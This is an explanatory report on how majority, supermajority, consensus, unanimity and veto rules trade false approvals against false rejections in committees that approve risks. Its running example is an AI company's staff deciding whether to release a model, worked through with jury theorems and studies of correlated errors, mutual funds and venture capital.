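# Majority, consensus, unanimity and veto in committees that approve risks

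## The decision and the rules compared

A risk-approval committee decides whether to allow a hazardous undertaking, such as a rocket launch, an experiment with dangerous germs or the release of an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Its members review evidence that is mostly technical and always incomplete, then approve or refuse. The committee's decision rule sets how many members must approve and whether one member can block the others. The usual rules are majority vote, consensus, unanimity and a veto for a single member. Two committees with the same members, evidence and opinions can reach opposite decisions if their rules differ.

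Suppose that an AI company has trained a new model, and seven of its staff must decide whether to release it. Testers have spent weeks trying to get the model to plan an attack on a power grid or explain how to make a biological weapon, and they have mostly failed. They would get the same result from a safe model and from a dangerous one whose worst abilities they had not managed to bring out. All seven staff have read the reports, and a few have talked to the testers or tried the model themselves. Each leans for or against release, but none of them knows whether the model is safe.

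### Two errors and their costs

The committee can err by approving a model that is too dangerous (a false approval) or by rejecting one that is safe enough (a false rejection). Both terms refer to the risk at the time of the decision, regardless of what happened next. If engineers would never knowingly accept a one-in-three chance of an explosion, approving a rocket with that chance is a false approval even if the rocket reaches orbit. Such errors can go unnoticed when the outcome is good, which is one reason nobody can count them just by reading a committee's records.

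Statisticians number these two kinds of error. Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, called rejecting a true hypothesis an error of the first kind and distinguished it from accepting a false one. Later writers have not used the numbering consistently, so plain names are safer. *Commitee decisions* (Laslier and Weibull, 2006), a mathematical study of voting in committees, uses "type I" for acquitting the guilty, while most statisticians would use it for convicting the innocent.

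A committee can easily avoid either error if it ignores the other. One that refuses every proposal makes no false approvals, but it also blocks every satellite launch and model release, including models that would have helped chemists find new drugs. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described the same difficulty in the courts in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*, first published in 1814. He wrote that judges who waited for mathematical certainty could never judge, and that letting crimes go unpunished is also dangerous.

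So the committee has to decide how many times worse a false approval is than a false rejection. Call this ratio R, and let p be the chance that the model is too dangerous. If a false rejection counts as a loss of 1, the expected loss is pR from approving and 1 − p from refusing. These are equal when p = 1/(1 + R), so a person deciding alone should approve only if the chance of danger is lower than that. The limit is 50% when R = 1, 1% when R = 99, and 0.01% when R = 9,999. Laslier and Weibull use the same comparison in their model and let each member weigh the two mistakes differently, so members who read the evidence alike can still disagree on the vote.

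The ratio rises when a catastrophe is possible, most obviously because the harm is larger. A false rejection loses at most the benefits of the proposal, while a false approval can do many times that much harm, which may fall on people who had no say. Errors also differ in whether anyone can undo them. The seven can reconsider a refused model next month, but if they approve a model and the company publishes its weights (the numbers that make it work, which anyone can then copy), nobody can recall it. Laplace thought that the impossibility of correcting a wrongful execution was the strongest argument against the death penalty, and observed that people naturally demand much stronger proof for an execution than for a few months in jail.

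The ratio is not high in every case. A committee that refuses a vaccine trial in the middle of an epidemic may do more damage than one that approves a mediocre vaccine. Theory cannot determine the ratio either. Neyman and Pearson held that mathematics can show how to control the two risks, but that the investigator must decide how to balance them.

### The rules

Under majority rule, a proposal passes if more than half vote yes. The result can depend on whether that means half of the votes cast or half of all members. If three of the seven members vote yes, two vote no and two abstain, the proposal has a majority of the votes cast but not of the members. The Council of the European Union, where ministers of the member states meet, counts all members. A simple majority there is 14 of the 27 states, according to the Council's *How does the Council vote?*. In this report, "required votes" means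 the number of yes votes, out of all members, needed for approval. Counted the Council's way, the AI company's committee has four required votes.

A supermajority rule requires more votes than a simple majority. In a committee of seven, a two-thirds rule requires five votes and a three-quarters rule requires six. The treaty that founded the World Trade Organization (WTO) uses both fractions. It requires two-thirds to admit a new member, and three-quarters to excuse a member from an obligation when the members cannot reach consensus.

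Strict unanimity requires every member to vote yes, but some institutions use the word more loosely. When the Council of the European Union decides by unanimity, on foreign policy for example, a vote against blocks the decision but an abstention does not. If a risk committee requires unanimity in its charter but doesn't specify how abstentions count, it is unclear whether a doubtful member can block a release by abstaining.

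Consensus depends on whether anyone objects. A footnote in the WTO treaty defines a decision by consensus as one to which no member present at the meeting formally objects. Members need not vote, or even agree. This definition is still in force. South Centre's *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO* (2026), an analysis by a think tank of developing countries, explains that procedural rules could add notice periods or a silence procedure, under which a text passes unless someone objects in time, but could not change the definition because they rank below the treaty. Consensus in this sense is easier to reach than strict unanimity, because a proposal can pass even when some members have doubts but keep quiet, or miss the meeting.

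A veto is the power of a named member or body to block approval alone, however the others vote. The best-known example is in the United Nations Security Council. Article 27 of the UN Charter, reproduced in the United Nations' *Vote and Majority Required*, requires nine yes votes from the fifteen members on any matter of substance, including the "concurring votes" of the five permanent members. In practice, a permanent member can abstain without blocking a resolution, although the article read literally requires all five to vote yes. *The Procedure of the UN Security Council*, a reference work on the Council's practice, records that the Council adopted resolution 2504 in 2020 with four of the five abstaining.

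The five rules treat the same ballots differently. Suppose six of the AI company's seven members vote for release, and the seventh votes no in one case and abstains in another. If a proposal fails, the model stays unreleased.

| Rule | What approval takes | Six yes, one no | Six yes, one abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 4 yes votes | Passes | Passes |
| Supermajority of three-quarters | 6 yes votes | Passes | Passes |
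| Consensus | No objection from anyone present | Fails if the dissenter formally objects | Passes |
| Unanimity, strict | 7 yes votes | Fails | Fails |
| Unanimity, as in the Council of the European Union | No member votes no | Fails | Passes |
| Majority, with a veto for one named member | 4 yes votes and no veto | Fails if the dissenter holds the veto and uses it; otherwise passes | Passes, unless the rule demands the veto holder's yes |

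The abstention is the more revealing of the two cases because it separates strict unanimity from every other rule in the table and shows that a veto can be designed in two ways. A company can give its head of security the power to object, so that silence counts as consent, or require the head of security's signature, so that silence blocks the release. Requiring the signature is more cautious for a committee worried about false approvals, because the release then waits if the veto holder is absent, overworked or undecided.

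### A veto for one and a veto for all

The Council of the European Union describes unanimity as giving every member state a veto, and people commonly describe it the same way. This is fair in that one no vote can block approval, but majority rule with a veto for one member blocks less than unanimity does, at least if that member doesn't refuse everything. Seven members who each vote yes or no can produce 128 patterns of votes. Majority rule approves 64 of them, or 42 if one named member has a veto. A requirement of six votes approves 8, and unanimity approves 1. These counts are not probabilities of approval, because people who have read the same reports tend to vote alike, which makes some patterns much more likely than others.

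A single veto also gives the power to block a release to one person whom the organisation has picked, presumably for knowledge or independence. Under unanimity, any member can block a release, including the one who knows least about biological weapons.

Someone without a vote can also hold a veto. The president of the United States does not vote on bills in Congress but can veto them after both houses have passed them. The AI company could likewise give a veto to a security chief who does not sit on the committee, and who might use it a week after the meeting, when a late test result comes in. Under unanimity, members cannot block a decision once the votes have been counted.

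Where a veto is cast as a vote, a low count of vetoes is weak evidence that the veto holder seldom disagreed. The Procedure of the UN Security Council counts a permanent member's no vote as a veto only if it defeats a draft that had the nine yes votes needed to pass. The United States once voted against a draft that Australia also opposed and on which five other members abstained. The draft received eight yes votes, one too few to pass, so the American no vote was not a veto.

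### Binding votes and advice

A committee's vote often does not settle the matter, although everything above assumes that it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) distinguishes commissions that form a collective belief, which then serves as advice, from commissions that act, for instance by setting a budget. A binding vote on releasing a model is an act, because the company may not publish the model without the required votes. If the vote is advisory, the person who receives the advice, perhaps the chief executive, may publish the model regardless.

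In an advisory committee, a unanimity requirement determines only when the committee may use the word "recommend"; it cannot block a decision. Information can also be lost, because a chief executive who hears only that the committee did not recommend release cannot tell whether six of the seven members supported it or none did. An adviser does better to report the vote count and the reasons. Similarly, a safety officer who can only urge the chief executive to stop has no veto, however senior the title.

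Before ministers vote in the Council of the European Union, their permanent representatives may announce how the ministers intend to vote. This "indicative vote" is not binding, but it helps the presidency judge whether a text is ready. Laslier and Weibull study a similar procedure, the straw vote, in which committee members show one another their leanings before the same members cast the binding vote.

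### Why the theory is about juries

Most of the mathematics of these rules concerns criminal trials. It began with a book-length essay of 1785, known as the *Essai*, in which the philosopher and mathematician Condorcet applied probability theory to decisions made by voting. As Barnett explains in *The French Connection* (2020), Condorcet wanted to know how citizens could be sure that juries, legislatures and electorates decide correctly, and he treated each vote as having some probability of being right. The essay is the source of what is now called Condorcet's jury theorem, which describes when a majority is more reliable than a single person. Condorcet first assumed that voters have equal insight, do not influence one another and vote in good faith, and later in the book he considered what happens when these assumptions fail.

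Juries suited the purpose because everybody agrees that a correct verdict convicts the guilty and frees the innocent. The two possible errors also differ in seriousness. Condorcet estimated the probabilities of condemning an innocent person and of acquitting a guilty one, and Crépel, in the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* entry on Condorcet, traces the modern theory of statistical tests back through Laplace to this work. When Neyman and Pearson introduced their two errors, they recalled Laplace's question of how many judges' votes a conviction should require, and answered that it depends on the consequences, such as whether the punishment is death or a fine. In a later reply to a critic, Neyman (1956) credited Laplace with the idea of assigning a loss to faulty judgments.

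The theory applies to a risk committee if "convict" is read as "approve" and "acquit" as "refuse". Convicting the innocent then corresponds to approving the dangerous, and acquitting the guilty to refusing the safe. A guilty defendant corresponds to a safe model because the match depends on their places in the procedure. Conviction, like approval, is the step that needs votes and does the graver harm if it is wrong. A cautious committee presumes danger until the evidence overcomes that presumption, just as a court presumes innocence.

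The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the eighteenth century that it is better that ten guilty persons escape than that one innocent suffer. *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg*, a paper on jury voting, states the natural inference that if convicting the innocent is the worse error, conviction should require more votes. The same reasoning leads people to want unanimity for hazardous decisions, but Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) showed in *Convicting the Innocent* that this reasoning can fail when jurors take the voting rule into account.

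The correspondence is limited because a verdict is right or wrong depending on what the defendant has already done, whereas whether a model is too dangerous depends partly on what other people will do with it in the future and partly on how much risk the company or the public will accept. Laslier and Weibull assume that all members agree on the right decision once the facts are known. This assumption fails when two members accept different levels of risk, since they can disagree even if neither has misread the evidence.

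The stakes also differ. If Blackstone's ten to one means that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, it would permit a conviction whenever the chance of innocence is below one in eleven, or about 9%. Few people would accept a 9% chance that a newly released model could cause a catastrophe.

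## How the number of required votes trades one error for the other

The danger that remains after a committee approves something depends on how often its members are wrong and how many of them had to agree. This is easy to calculate if members err independently and vote sincerely, meaning that each follows their own signal (their private, fallible evidence). Real committees often break both conditions, but the simple case separates the effect of counting votes from everything else that happens in a meeting.

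### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet's theorem concerns a committee with an odd number of members who choose by majority between two options, one of which is right. *A Generalized Condorcet Jury Theorem with Two Independent Probabilities of Error* (Kirstein and v. Wangenheim, 2010) lists its conditions: everybody votes, nobody confers beforehand, each member has the same probability q of being right, the members' errors are independent, and nobody gains by voting against their own judgement. If q is above one half, the majority is more likely to be right than a single member, and adding two members makes it more likely still. Its chance of being right approaches certainty as the committee grows.

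If each member is right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 78% of the time with three members and 87% with seven. Accuracy improves because four people out of seven seldom make the same mistake by chance. If each member is right less than half the time, adding members makes the majority less accurate. For example, when each is right 40% of the time, a majority of seven is right only 29% of the time.

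A single probability of being right is too coarse a measure for a committee that approves risks, because it doesn't show which error the members tend to make. Condorcet saw that one error can do more harm than the other and wanted different quorums in such cases, but Kirstein and v. Wangenheim note that he never considered that one might also be more frequent. They give each error its own probability and find that enlarging a committee that decides by majority always improves its decisions if both probabilities are below one half, but makes them worse beyond a certain size if one probability is above one half.

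Majority rule can easily fail when dangers are hard to find, because each member may then approve more than half of the dangerous proposals. Suppose that each member approves 90% of safe proposals but also 60% of dangerous ones. A committee of seven deciding by majority approves 71% of the dangerous proposals, and a committee of several hundred approves nearly all of them. The members can still tell safe from dangerous to some extent, so changing the number of required votes can correct this. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, point out that a growing committee approaches perfect decisions if the required share of votes lies between the two approval rates. In this case any share between 60% and 90% would do, such as three-quarters.

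### Seven members and seven possible thresholds

In the earlier example, seven staff at an AI company must decide whether to release a model. If each of them misses a real danger 30% of the time and raises a false alarm 20% of the time, each votes yes on 30% of dangerous models and 80% of safe ones. These figures are invented, and a real company would struggle to estimate its own.

If n members each vote yes with probability a, the chance that at least k of them do so is

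P(at least k) = Σ C(n, j) aʲ (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j from k to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j members out of n. Under unanimity the sum has a single term, so the seven approve a dangerous model with probability 0.3⁷ and a safe one with probability 0.8⁷. Putting 0.3 and 0.8 into the formula for each possible number of required votes gives this table:

| Required votes out of 7 | Share of dangerous models approved | Share of safe models approved |
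|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.8% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 67.1% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 35.3% | 99.5% |
| 4 (majority) | 12.6% | 96.7% |
| 5 | 2.9% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 0.38% | 57.7% |
| 7 (unanimity) | 0.02% | 21.0% |

Each additional required vote lowers the share of dangerous models approved and the share of safe models approved, so no threshold beats another on both errors. A majority rule approves about one dangerous model in eight. Unanimity reduces that to about one in 4,600, but it also rejects almost four out of five safe models.

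As the number of required votes rises, each added vote blocks more safe models for every dangerous one it blocks. Going from four required votes to five blocks another 9.7% of the dangerous models and 11.5% of the safe ones. Going from six to seven blocks another 0.36% of the dangerous models and 36.7% of the safe ones.

### The best number of required votes

Raising the number of required votes from six to seven changes a committee's decision only when exactly six members vote yes, so whether the change is worthwhile depends on how likely danger is in that situation. Laslier and Weibull use this comparison to explain their formula for the best threshold. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan had already derived the best rule in a general form in *The optimal decision rule for fixed-size committees in dichotomous choice situations* (1997).

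In the example, a yes vote is 0.8/0.3, or 2.67, times as likely if the model is safe as if it is dangerous. A no vote is 0.7/0.2, or 3.5, times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is safe. Because the members err independently, these factors multiply. Six yes votes and one no are therefore 2.67⁶/3.5, or about 103, times as likely if the model is safe. The ratio is about 959 for seven yes votes, 11 for five and only 1.2 for four.

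The votes have to be combined with what was known before them. If 10% of the models that reach the committee are dangerous, the odds on safety are 9 to 1 before anyone votes. They become 99 to 1 after five yes votes, 925 to 1 after six and 8,630 to 1 after seven. Keeping the chance of danger below 1/(1 + R), where R is the cost ratio, is the same as requiring odds on safety better than R to 1. So the committee should approve if

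(prior odds on safety) × (odds from the votes) > R,

and the best number of required votes is the smallest number of yes votes that passes this test.

If a false approval is 300 times as bad as a false rejection, the committee needs six yes votes. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the vote must be unanimous. A simple majority is enough for Blackstone's ratio of ten, since four yes votes bring the odds to 10.6 to 1.

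Some poor choices of voting rule do much more harm than others. If a false rejection counts as a loss of 1 and a false approval as a loss of 300, the average loss per model is 0.49 with six required votes, 0.72 under unanimity and 3.81 under majority rule. Refusing every model without review would give an average loss of 0.90, so a company with these stakes would lose about four times as much by letting a majority decide as by releasing nothing. If a false approval counts as a loss of 1,000 instead, the average loss is 0.76 with six required votes and 0.73 under unanimity, so the choice between those two rules matters little.

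The prior odds matter as much as the cost ratio, though they get less attention in arguments about voting rules. If only 1% of the models are dangerous, five votes are enough at a cost ratio of 1,000, and six at 10,000. Two directors can agree about the harm a bad release would do and the quality of the reviewers, but want different rules because one expects more dangerous models to come before the committee.

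The result also depends on how the ballot is worded. Laslier and Weibull distinguish a vote that follows the member's signal from a vote for whatever decision would be best on that signal alone. When the stakes are high, the two votes can differ. A member whose only evidence is a signal of safety faces odds of 24 to 1 in favor of safety, or a 4% chance of danger, but at a cost ratio of 300 the acceptable chance is 0.33%. So if the company asks each member "would you release this model on your own authority?", all seven should answer no every time, however good the model. The calculation works only if the ballot asks which way the member's evidence points and leaves the caution to the number of required votes.

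### When seven yes votes are not enough

At a cost ratio of 10,000, the committee should refuse a model even if all seven members vote yes, because the chance of danger is still about 1 in 8,600, above the limit of about 1 in 10,000. Laslier and Weibull write such a rule as requiring n + 1 votes, one more than the committee has members. Approving models on a unanimous yes would cost the company slightly more, on average, than refusing every model.

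A model with seven yes votes is almost certainly safe, but seven opinions of this quality cannot provide as much assurance as the stakes require. No voting rule is stricter than unanimity, so the company needs better evidence or lower stakes. If better tests cut each member's misses from 30% to 25%, seven yes votes would bring the odds to about 31,000 to 1. If misses stayed at 30%, an eighth independent member who also voted yes would bring the odds to 23,000 to 1. The company could also lower the cost ratio by keeping the weights private and offering the model only through its own servers, so that it could withdraw the model later.

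Adding members can reduce both errors together, which no change of threshold can do. With twenty-one members of the same ability and a cost ratio of 10,000, the best rule requires fifteen votes. This committee would approve about 0.01% of dangerous models and 89% of safe ones. Seven members under unanimity would approve twice that share of dangerous models and only 21% of safe ones. The comparison depends heavily on members judging independently, because twenty-one people who rely on the same test report are in effect a much smaller committee.

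The fifteen votes are 71% of the committee, a lower share than the seven could have used, because the cost ratio adds a fixed number of votes whatever the size of the committee. In the example, changing one vote from no to yes multiplies the odds by 9.3, so a cost ratio 9.3 times as high calls for one more vote, whether the committee has twenty members or two hundred. In a very large committee the extra votes hardly change the required share, which here settles at about 56%. Laslier and Weibull prove the general result that, if members are equally good at recognising both states, simple majority is the best rule for a very large committee even when one error is much worse than the other. They admit that this looks odd. Risk committees are small, so the result does not justify using majority rule in them.

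### Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies

Sah and Stiglitz studied the same trade in firms that choose investment projects. Their model also includes the cost of the reviewers' time.

Several of their results bear on the choice of threshold. The worse the projects that come in, the more votes a committee should require. A larger committee should also require more votes, but the increase should be smaller than the increase in members. If the two kinds of individual error are equally common, the best rule moves closer to a majority as the judges improve. If the seven staff improved until each made either mistake only 10% of the time, five votes would be enough at a cost ratio of 1,000, whereas the weaker staff needed all seven. Requiring unanimity partly compensates for poor judges, so a company may do better to train its reviewers or give them more time with the model.

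Sah and Stiglitz then compare the committee with two other ways to organise approval. In a hierarchy, each level reviews only the proposals that the level below has approved. A proposal needs every level's approval, so a hierarchy of seven makes the same errors as a unanimous committee of seven, but it uses less labour because reviewing stops at the first rejection. With the error rates of the example, a dangerous model would get 1.4 reviews on average and a safe one 4.0, while all seven committee members review every model. The hierarchy is slower, though, because its reviews happen one after another.

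In what Sah and Stiglitz call a polyarchy, a proposal goes ahead as soon as any one of several units approves it, which is equivalent to requiring one vote. Seven such units would approve 92% of the dangerous models in the example. Sah and Stiglitz find that as projects improve, polyarchies perform better relative to committees, and committees relative to hierarchies, since extra scrutiny mostly stops good proposals when most proposals are good.

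An organisation can end up requiring unanimity without ever voting for it, by adding required signatures to a form. *Organizational Structure as a Determinant of Performance* (Csaszar, 2012) mentions Procter & Gamble, where proposals for new products often went through more than 40 reviews before they reached the chief executive. If each reviewer independently passed 95% of good proposals, only 13% would pass all 40 reviews.

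### One incompetent member

So far all seven members have been equally good. If one of them stops reading the reports and flips a coin instead, the share of safe models approved under majority rule falls from 96.7% to 94.2%, and the share of dangerous models approved rises from 12.6% to 16.3%. Under unanimity, the share of safe models approved falls by more than a third, from 21% to 13%, and the share of dangerous models approved rises from 0.02% to 0.04%.

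*Variable Competence and Collective Performance* (2020), a mathematical comparison of majority rule and unanimity, concludes that adding an incompetent voter does more harm than losing a competent one under unanimity, but less under majority rule. Under majority rule, a group can always make up for an incompetent voter by adding a competent one, which is not always possible under unanimity.

The comparison measures performance by the chance of a correct decision, which treats both errors as equally bad. A committee that considers one error much worse than the other should look at them separately. If the coin-flipper joins the seven as an eighth member under unanimity, the committee makes half as many false approvals and half as many correct ones, so the company loses useful releases but is no less safe.

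Under unanimity, a member who always votes yes is more dangerous than one who always votes no. A member who always votes no stops every release, which the company would notice within weeks. A member who always votes yes effectively reduces a committee of seven to six, which more than triples the share of dangerous models approved, to 0.07%. Nobody would notice this from the minutes, because they would still record seven yes votes.

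### Evidence from mutual funds

Csaszar tested the trade-off between the two errors on 609 mutual funds, which made 153,457 decisions to buy stocks between late 2004 and early 2007. Funds are unusually suitable because regulators make them disclose their holdings every quarter, so a researcher can see which stocks they passed over as well as which they bought. Most organisations keep no record of the good proposals they turned down.

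Csaszar sorted the funds using the research firm Morningstar's descriptions of how they were run. A single manager ran 324 of them. In 233, several managers decided together, which Csaszar treated as unanimity. In the other 52, each manager chose stocks for a separate part of the portfolio, so one person's approval was enough. Buying a stock counted as a mistake if it then did worse than the average of those the fund could have bought, and not buying it counted as a mistake if it did better. Since funds choose from different stocks, Csaszar compared each fund's errors with those of 100,000 random portfolios drawn from the stocks that fund could have bought.

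The results went in the direction Sah and Stiglitz predict. Funds where one approval was enough bought an average of 26 stocks a quarter, compared with 16 for the unanimous funds. The one-approval funds missed fewer good stocks and bought more bad ones, and both differences held after Csaszar controlled for the fund's size, risk and type of investment and the size of its parent firm. Funds with a single manager fell in between, but their difference from the unanimous funds was not statistically reliable.

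Csaszar found that the three kinds of fund made different mistakes, but when he added the two errors together, the total was about the same for all three and no better than picking stocks at random. The theory predicts this for people who, like stock pickers, can barely tell good from bad, because a higher threshold makes them buy fewer good and bad stocks alike.

The study is good evidence for the direction of the effect but weak evidence for its size. The statistical model explained less than 3% of the variation in either error. When a description named several managers but did not mention how they worked together, Csaszar assumed they had to agree. Almost no fund used a threshold between one vote and all of them, so the study cannot show whether six votes out of seven would have done better than either extreme.

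### Why some investors let one enthusiast decide

For venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies, false rejection is the worse error. Malenko, Nanda and colleagues (2020), in *Investment Committee Voting and the Financing of Innovation*, surveyed 55 of the largest firms investing in the United States, and 35 replied. For seed investments, the earliest stage, 60% of the firms let a single partner invest whatever the others thought, and another 30% did so unless someone used a veto. At the next stage, 20% let one partner decide. For mature companies the share was lower still, and most firms required a majority or unanimity. Most of the firms invest at every stage, so the same partners were changing their rule to suit the decision.

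The returns help to explain why. In data on 8,603 rounds of funding, at least three-quarters of seed investments returned nothing, but the top 1% returned about 125 times the money or more, compared with about 20 times for later rounds. An investor whose seed investment fails loses only the money invested, which is far less than the gain missed by turning down the next Google. Malenko, Nanda and colleagues report in *Catching outliers*, the version the *Journal of Finance* accepted in 2024, that the firms themselves give catching outliers as their reason.

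One mathematical model of voting in investment partnerships assumes that a company's value is the sum of many traits, such as its technology, its market and its team, and that each partner can judge one of them. If extreme values are common enough, an extraordinary company usually owes its value to one extraordinary trait and is mediocre in the rest. Most partners will therefore see something mediocre and vote no. In an example with five partners and 25 investments, the chance of at least one tenfold return is 56% if one vote is enough, 20% under majority rule and 15% under unanimity. The advantage of requiring only one vote disappears if partners care too much about their own favourites, because they then push through bad projects.

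Fitzgerald and Ray (2025), in *How do Venture Capitalists (actually) make investment decisions*, used the internal scores of an American startup accelerator, a programme that funds and trains new companies. The accelerator chose applicants by their average score. Fitzgerald and Ray compared 48 startups that it chose with 63 that it would have chosen instead by the highest score from any one judge. The startups with high averages were less likely to go out of business and later raised more money, but there was some evidence that the single-judge rule would have found more of the runaway successes. However, only the first group received the accelerator's money and training, which could explain some of the difference in survival.

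A committee guarding against catastrophe faces the reverse of the venture capitalist's problem, because the extreme outcomes are losses and one terrible trait can outweigh many good ones. In an appendix to their 2020 paper, Malenko and colleagues prove that in this case unanimity always rejects the very worst projects, while any lower threshold sometimes lets them through.

This seems to conflict with the earlier example, where six yes votes and one no favoured safety by 103 to 1, but there all seven members judged the same question with the same error rates, so the lone no was probably a false alarm. In the venture capital model, each member examines something different and judges it without error, so a lone no may come from the only one who examined the part with the problem. If only one of the AI company's seven staff can judge whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon,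 and that person votes no, the other six votes are hardly evidence that it wouldn't.

The guarantee also requires the committee's members, between them, to examine every trait that could prove disastrous. Malenko and colleagues show that if the partners can judge only some of an outstanding project's traits, the chance that one enthusiast gets it approved shrinks in proportion. By the same reasoning, if any of twenty features of a model could cause a catastrophe and the members between them understand five, unanimity will reliably stop only about a quarter of the worst models.

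## When the members' errors are not independent

If seven reviewers each miss 30% of dangerous models and their errors are independent, all seven will miss only about one dangerous model in 4,600. But colleagues often err for the same reason. Their seven yes votes may then carry little more information than one, and a strict voting rule protects the company far less than it would if their errors were independent.

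### Why members err together

A shared error is a mistake that several members make because they rely on the same evidence or assumptions. At the AI company, all seven staff read the same set of test reports. If the testers never checked whether the model could help someone sabotage a water-treatment plant, none of the seven will find that out from the reports, however carefully they read them. If they all trained in the same field, they may also assume that a model that refuses a dangerous request in English will refuse it in other languages.

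People can make the same error without speaking to one another. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) imagine a government in late 2007 that asks its economic advisers whether a recession is coming but doesn't let them communicate. If the published figures make the banks look healthier than they are, most reasonable advisers will be wrong. They will also tend to be wrong together if they interpret the figures with the same faulty theory, or even if the same bad weather gives them all headaches.

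A secret ballot stops members from copying one another's votes, but it does not make the votes independent in the sense that Condorcet's theorem requires. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, common causes still correlate them. Learning that one member was wrong gives some reason to think that the evidence was misleading, and therefore that the others were wrong too.

### The limit that shared evidence sets

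Krishna Ladha (1992) allowed votes to be correlated and showed that a majority can still approach certainty as the group grows, if the average correlation is low enough. Dietrich and Spiekermann count Ladha's papers among the most systematic work on the problem. They complain that this literature as a whole seldom explains where the correlation comes from, which makes it hard to tell whether a real committee meets the conditions. Many of the models also still imply that a huge group is practically never wrong.

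In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) model shared evidence as the reason jurors' errors are not independent. Every juror in a courtroom sees what the lawyers present, so adding jurors adds no evidence. It would if each juror could inspect the crime scene from a different angle and find a separate clue. Dietrich and List think that most real juries, and many committees and expert panels, also decide from shared evidence.

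In one model of jury voting, the truth influences the evidence, and the evidence influences the votes. Each juror has a better than even chance of reading the evidence as an ideal observer would. As the jury grows, its majority becomes almost certain to agree with the ideal observer. But the ideal observer is wrong whenever the evidence is misleading, so the chance of a correct majority approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading, which is usually below 100%.

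This limit also applies to unanimous votes. Suppose that 10% of models are dangerous, and that the company's test reports make 5% of dangerous models look safe and 5% of safe models look dangerous, even to an ideal reader. The odds that a model is safe after a unanimous yes then cannot exceed 9 × 0.95/0.05, or 171 to 1, however many members the committee has. If approving a dangerous model is 300 times as bad as rejecting a safe one, the committee should never approve a model on these reports alone.

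Dietrich and Spiekermann prove a related theorem in which members can do worse than a coin flip when the circumstances are misleading, provided that they beat a coin flip by any given margin at least as often as they fall short by that margin. For example, 80% of dangerous models might leave clear traces in the reports, and each member might spot the danger in 80% of those models but in only 20% of the others. One member would then catch 68% of dangerous models, a majority of seven would catch 78%, and a very large committee would catch 80%. A larger committee catches more dangerous models overall, but it is also more likely to miss the fifth that leave no clear traces.

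The members' votes become independent once everything that influenced them all is held fixed, including which tests the company ran. But if those tests were bad, each member is more likely to be wrong than right, which violates the other condition of Condorcet's theorem, competence. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls this the fundamental tension between independence and competence.

### A one-in-ten chance of a common judgement

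The example of the seven staff can include shared error as a mixture of two situations. In 90% of cases the members judge independently, as before. In the other 10% they all make one common judgement, which is as reliable as a single member's and so approves 30% of dangerous models and 80% of safe ones. Under unanimity, the share of dangerous models approved is

0.9 × 0.3⁷ + 0.1 × 0.3 = 3.02%.

Nearly all of this comes from the second term. The same calculation for the other thresholds gives:

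| Required votes out of 7 | Dangerous models approved if members are independent | Dangerous models approved with 10% common judgements | Safe models approved if members are independent | Safe models approved with 10% common judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (majority) | 12.6% | 14.3% | 96.7% | 95.0% |
| 5 | 2.9% | 5.6% | 85.2% | 84.7% |
| 6 | 0.38% | 3.3% | 57.7% | 59.9% |
| 7 (unanimity) | 0.02% | 3.0% | 21.0% | 26.9% |

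The results of majority rule hardly change, because it already let many dangerous models through. Unanimity approves about 138 times as many dangerous models as it did with independent members. Requiring seven votes instead of six is now a very poor trade-off, because it blocks another 0.3% of the dangerous models and another 33% of the safe ones.

Adding members does not lower the 3%, because when twenty-one people share a judgement, they are as likely to be wrong as one person. A committee of twenty-one that requires fifteen votes would approve 88% of safe models, far more than a committee of seven would under unanimity, but it would still approve 3.0% of dangerous ones.

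The 10% figure is invented, and a company would find it hard to estimate its own. But even if common judgements occurred in only 1% of cases, a committee that requires unanimity would approve 0.32% of dangerous models, about fifteen times the share it would approve if its members always judged independently.

For a company with a cost ratio of 300, the best rule is to require six votes if the committee members' errors are independent, and the average loss is 0.49 per model. With 10% common judgements, six votes is still the best threshold in the table, but the loss rises to 1.36. Refusing every model gives an average loss of 0.90, so this company would do better to disband the committee and release nothing.

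### When a unanimous yes is weak evidence

Under the mixture, a unanimous vote to approve is weaker evidence that a model is safe than a vote of six to one, or even five to two. Members who make a common judgement cannot split, so a split vote must come from members who judged independently, while a unanimous vote could have come from either situation. A vote of six to one is 103 times as likely for a safe model as for a dangerous one, but a vote of seven to nil is only 8.9 times as likely. If 10% of models are dangerous, the odds that a model is safe are 925 to 1 after a vote of six to one, 99 to 1 after five to two, and 80 to 1 after seven to nil.

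At a cost ratio of 300, the company should release the model after a vote of six to one but hold it back after a vote of seven to zero. A rule that approved only on exactly six votes would have an average loss of 0.70, lower than the loss from the ordinary thresholds or from always refusing. With these error rates, a unanimous yes becomes weaker evidence than a six-to-one vote once common judgements exceed about 0.6% of cases, well below the 10% used here.

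Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same pattern in police line-ups. They assumed, based on experiments with eyewitnesses, that a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. They also assumed that 1% of line-ups are biased, perhaps because only the suspect resembles the description, and that witnesses at these pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, the probability of guilt peaks after three unanimous witnesses and then falls, without ever reaching 95%. Even if only one line-up in ten thousand is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

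Their example from cryptography is closer to the testing of AI models. Programs often check whether a large number is prime by running a test that catches at least 75% of non-primes, and repeating it until the chance of error is below 2⁻¹²⁸. But the repetitions all run on one computer. Gunn and colleagues estimated that, after a month without error correction, the chance that a memory fault had made the program accept everything was more than 2⁸⁰ times the intended error rate. In the same way, if a bug in the AI company's testing software records every answer as harmless, it will also record the answers to ten thousand more prompts as harmless, whether or not they are.

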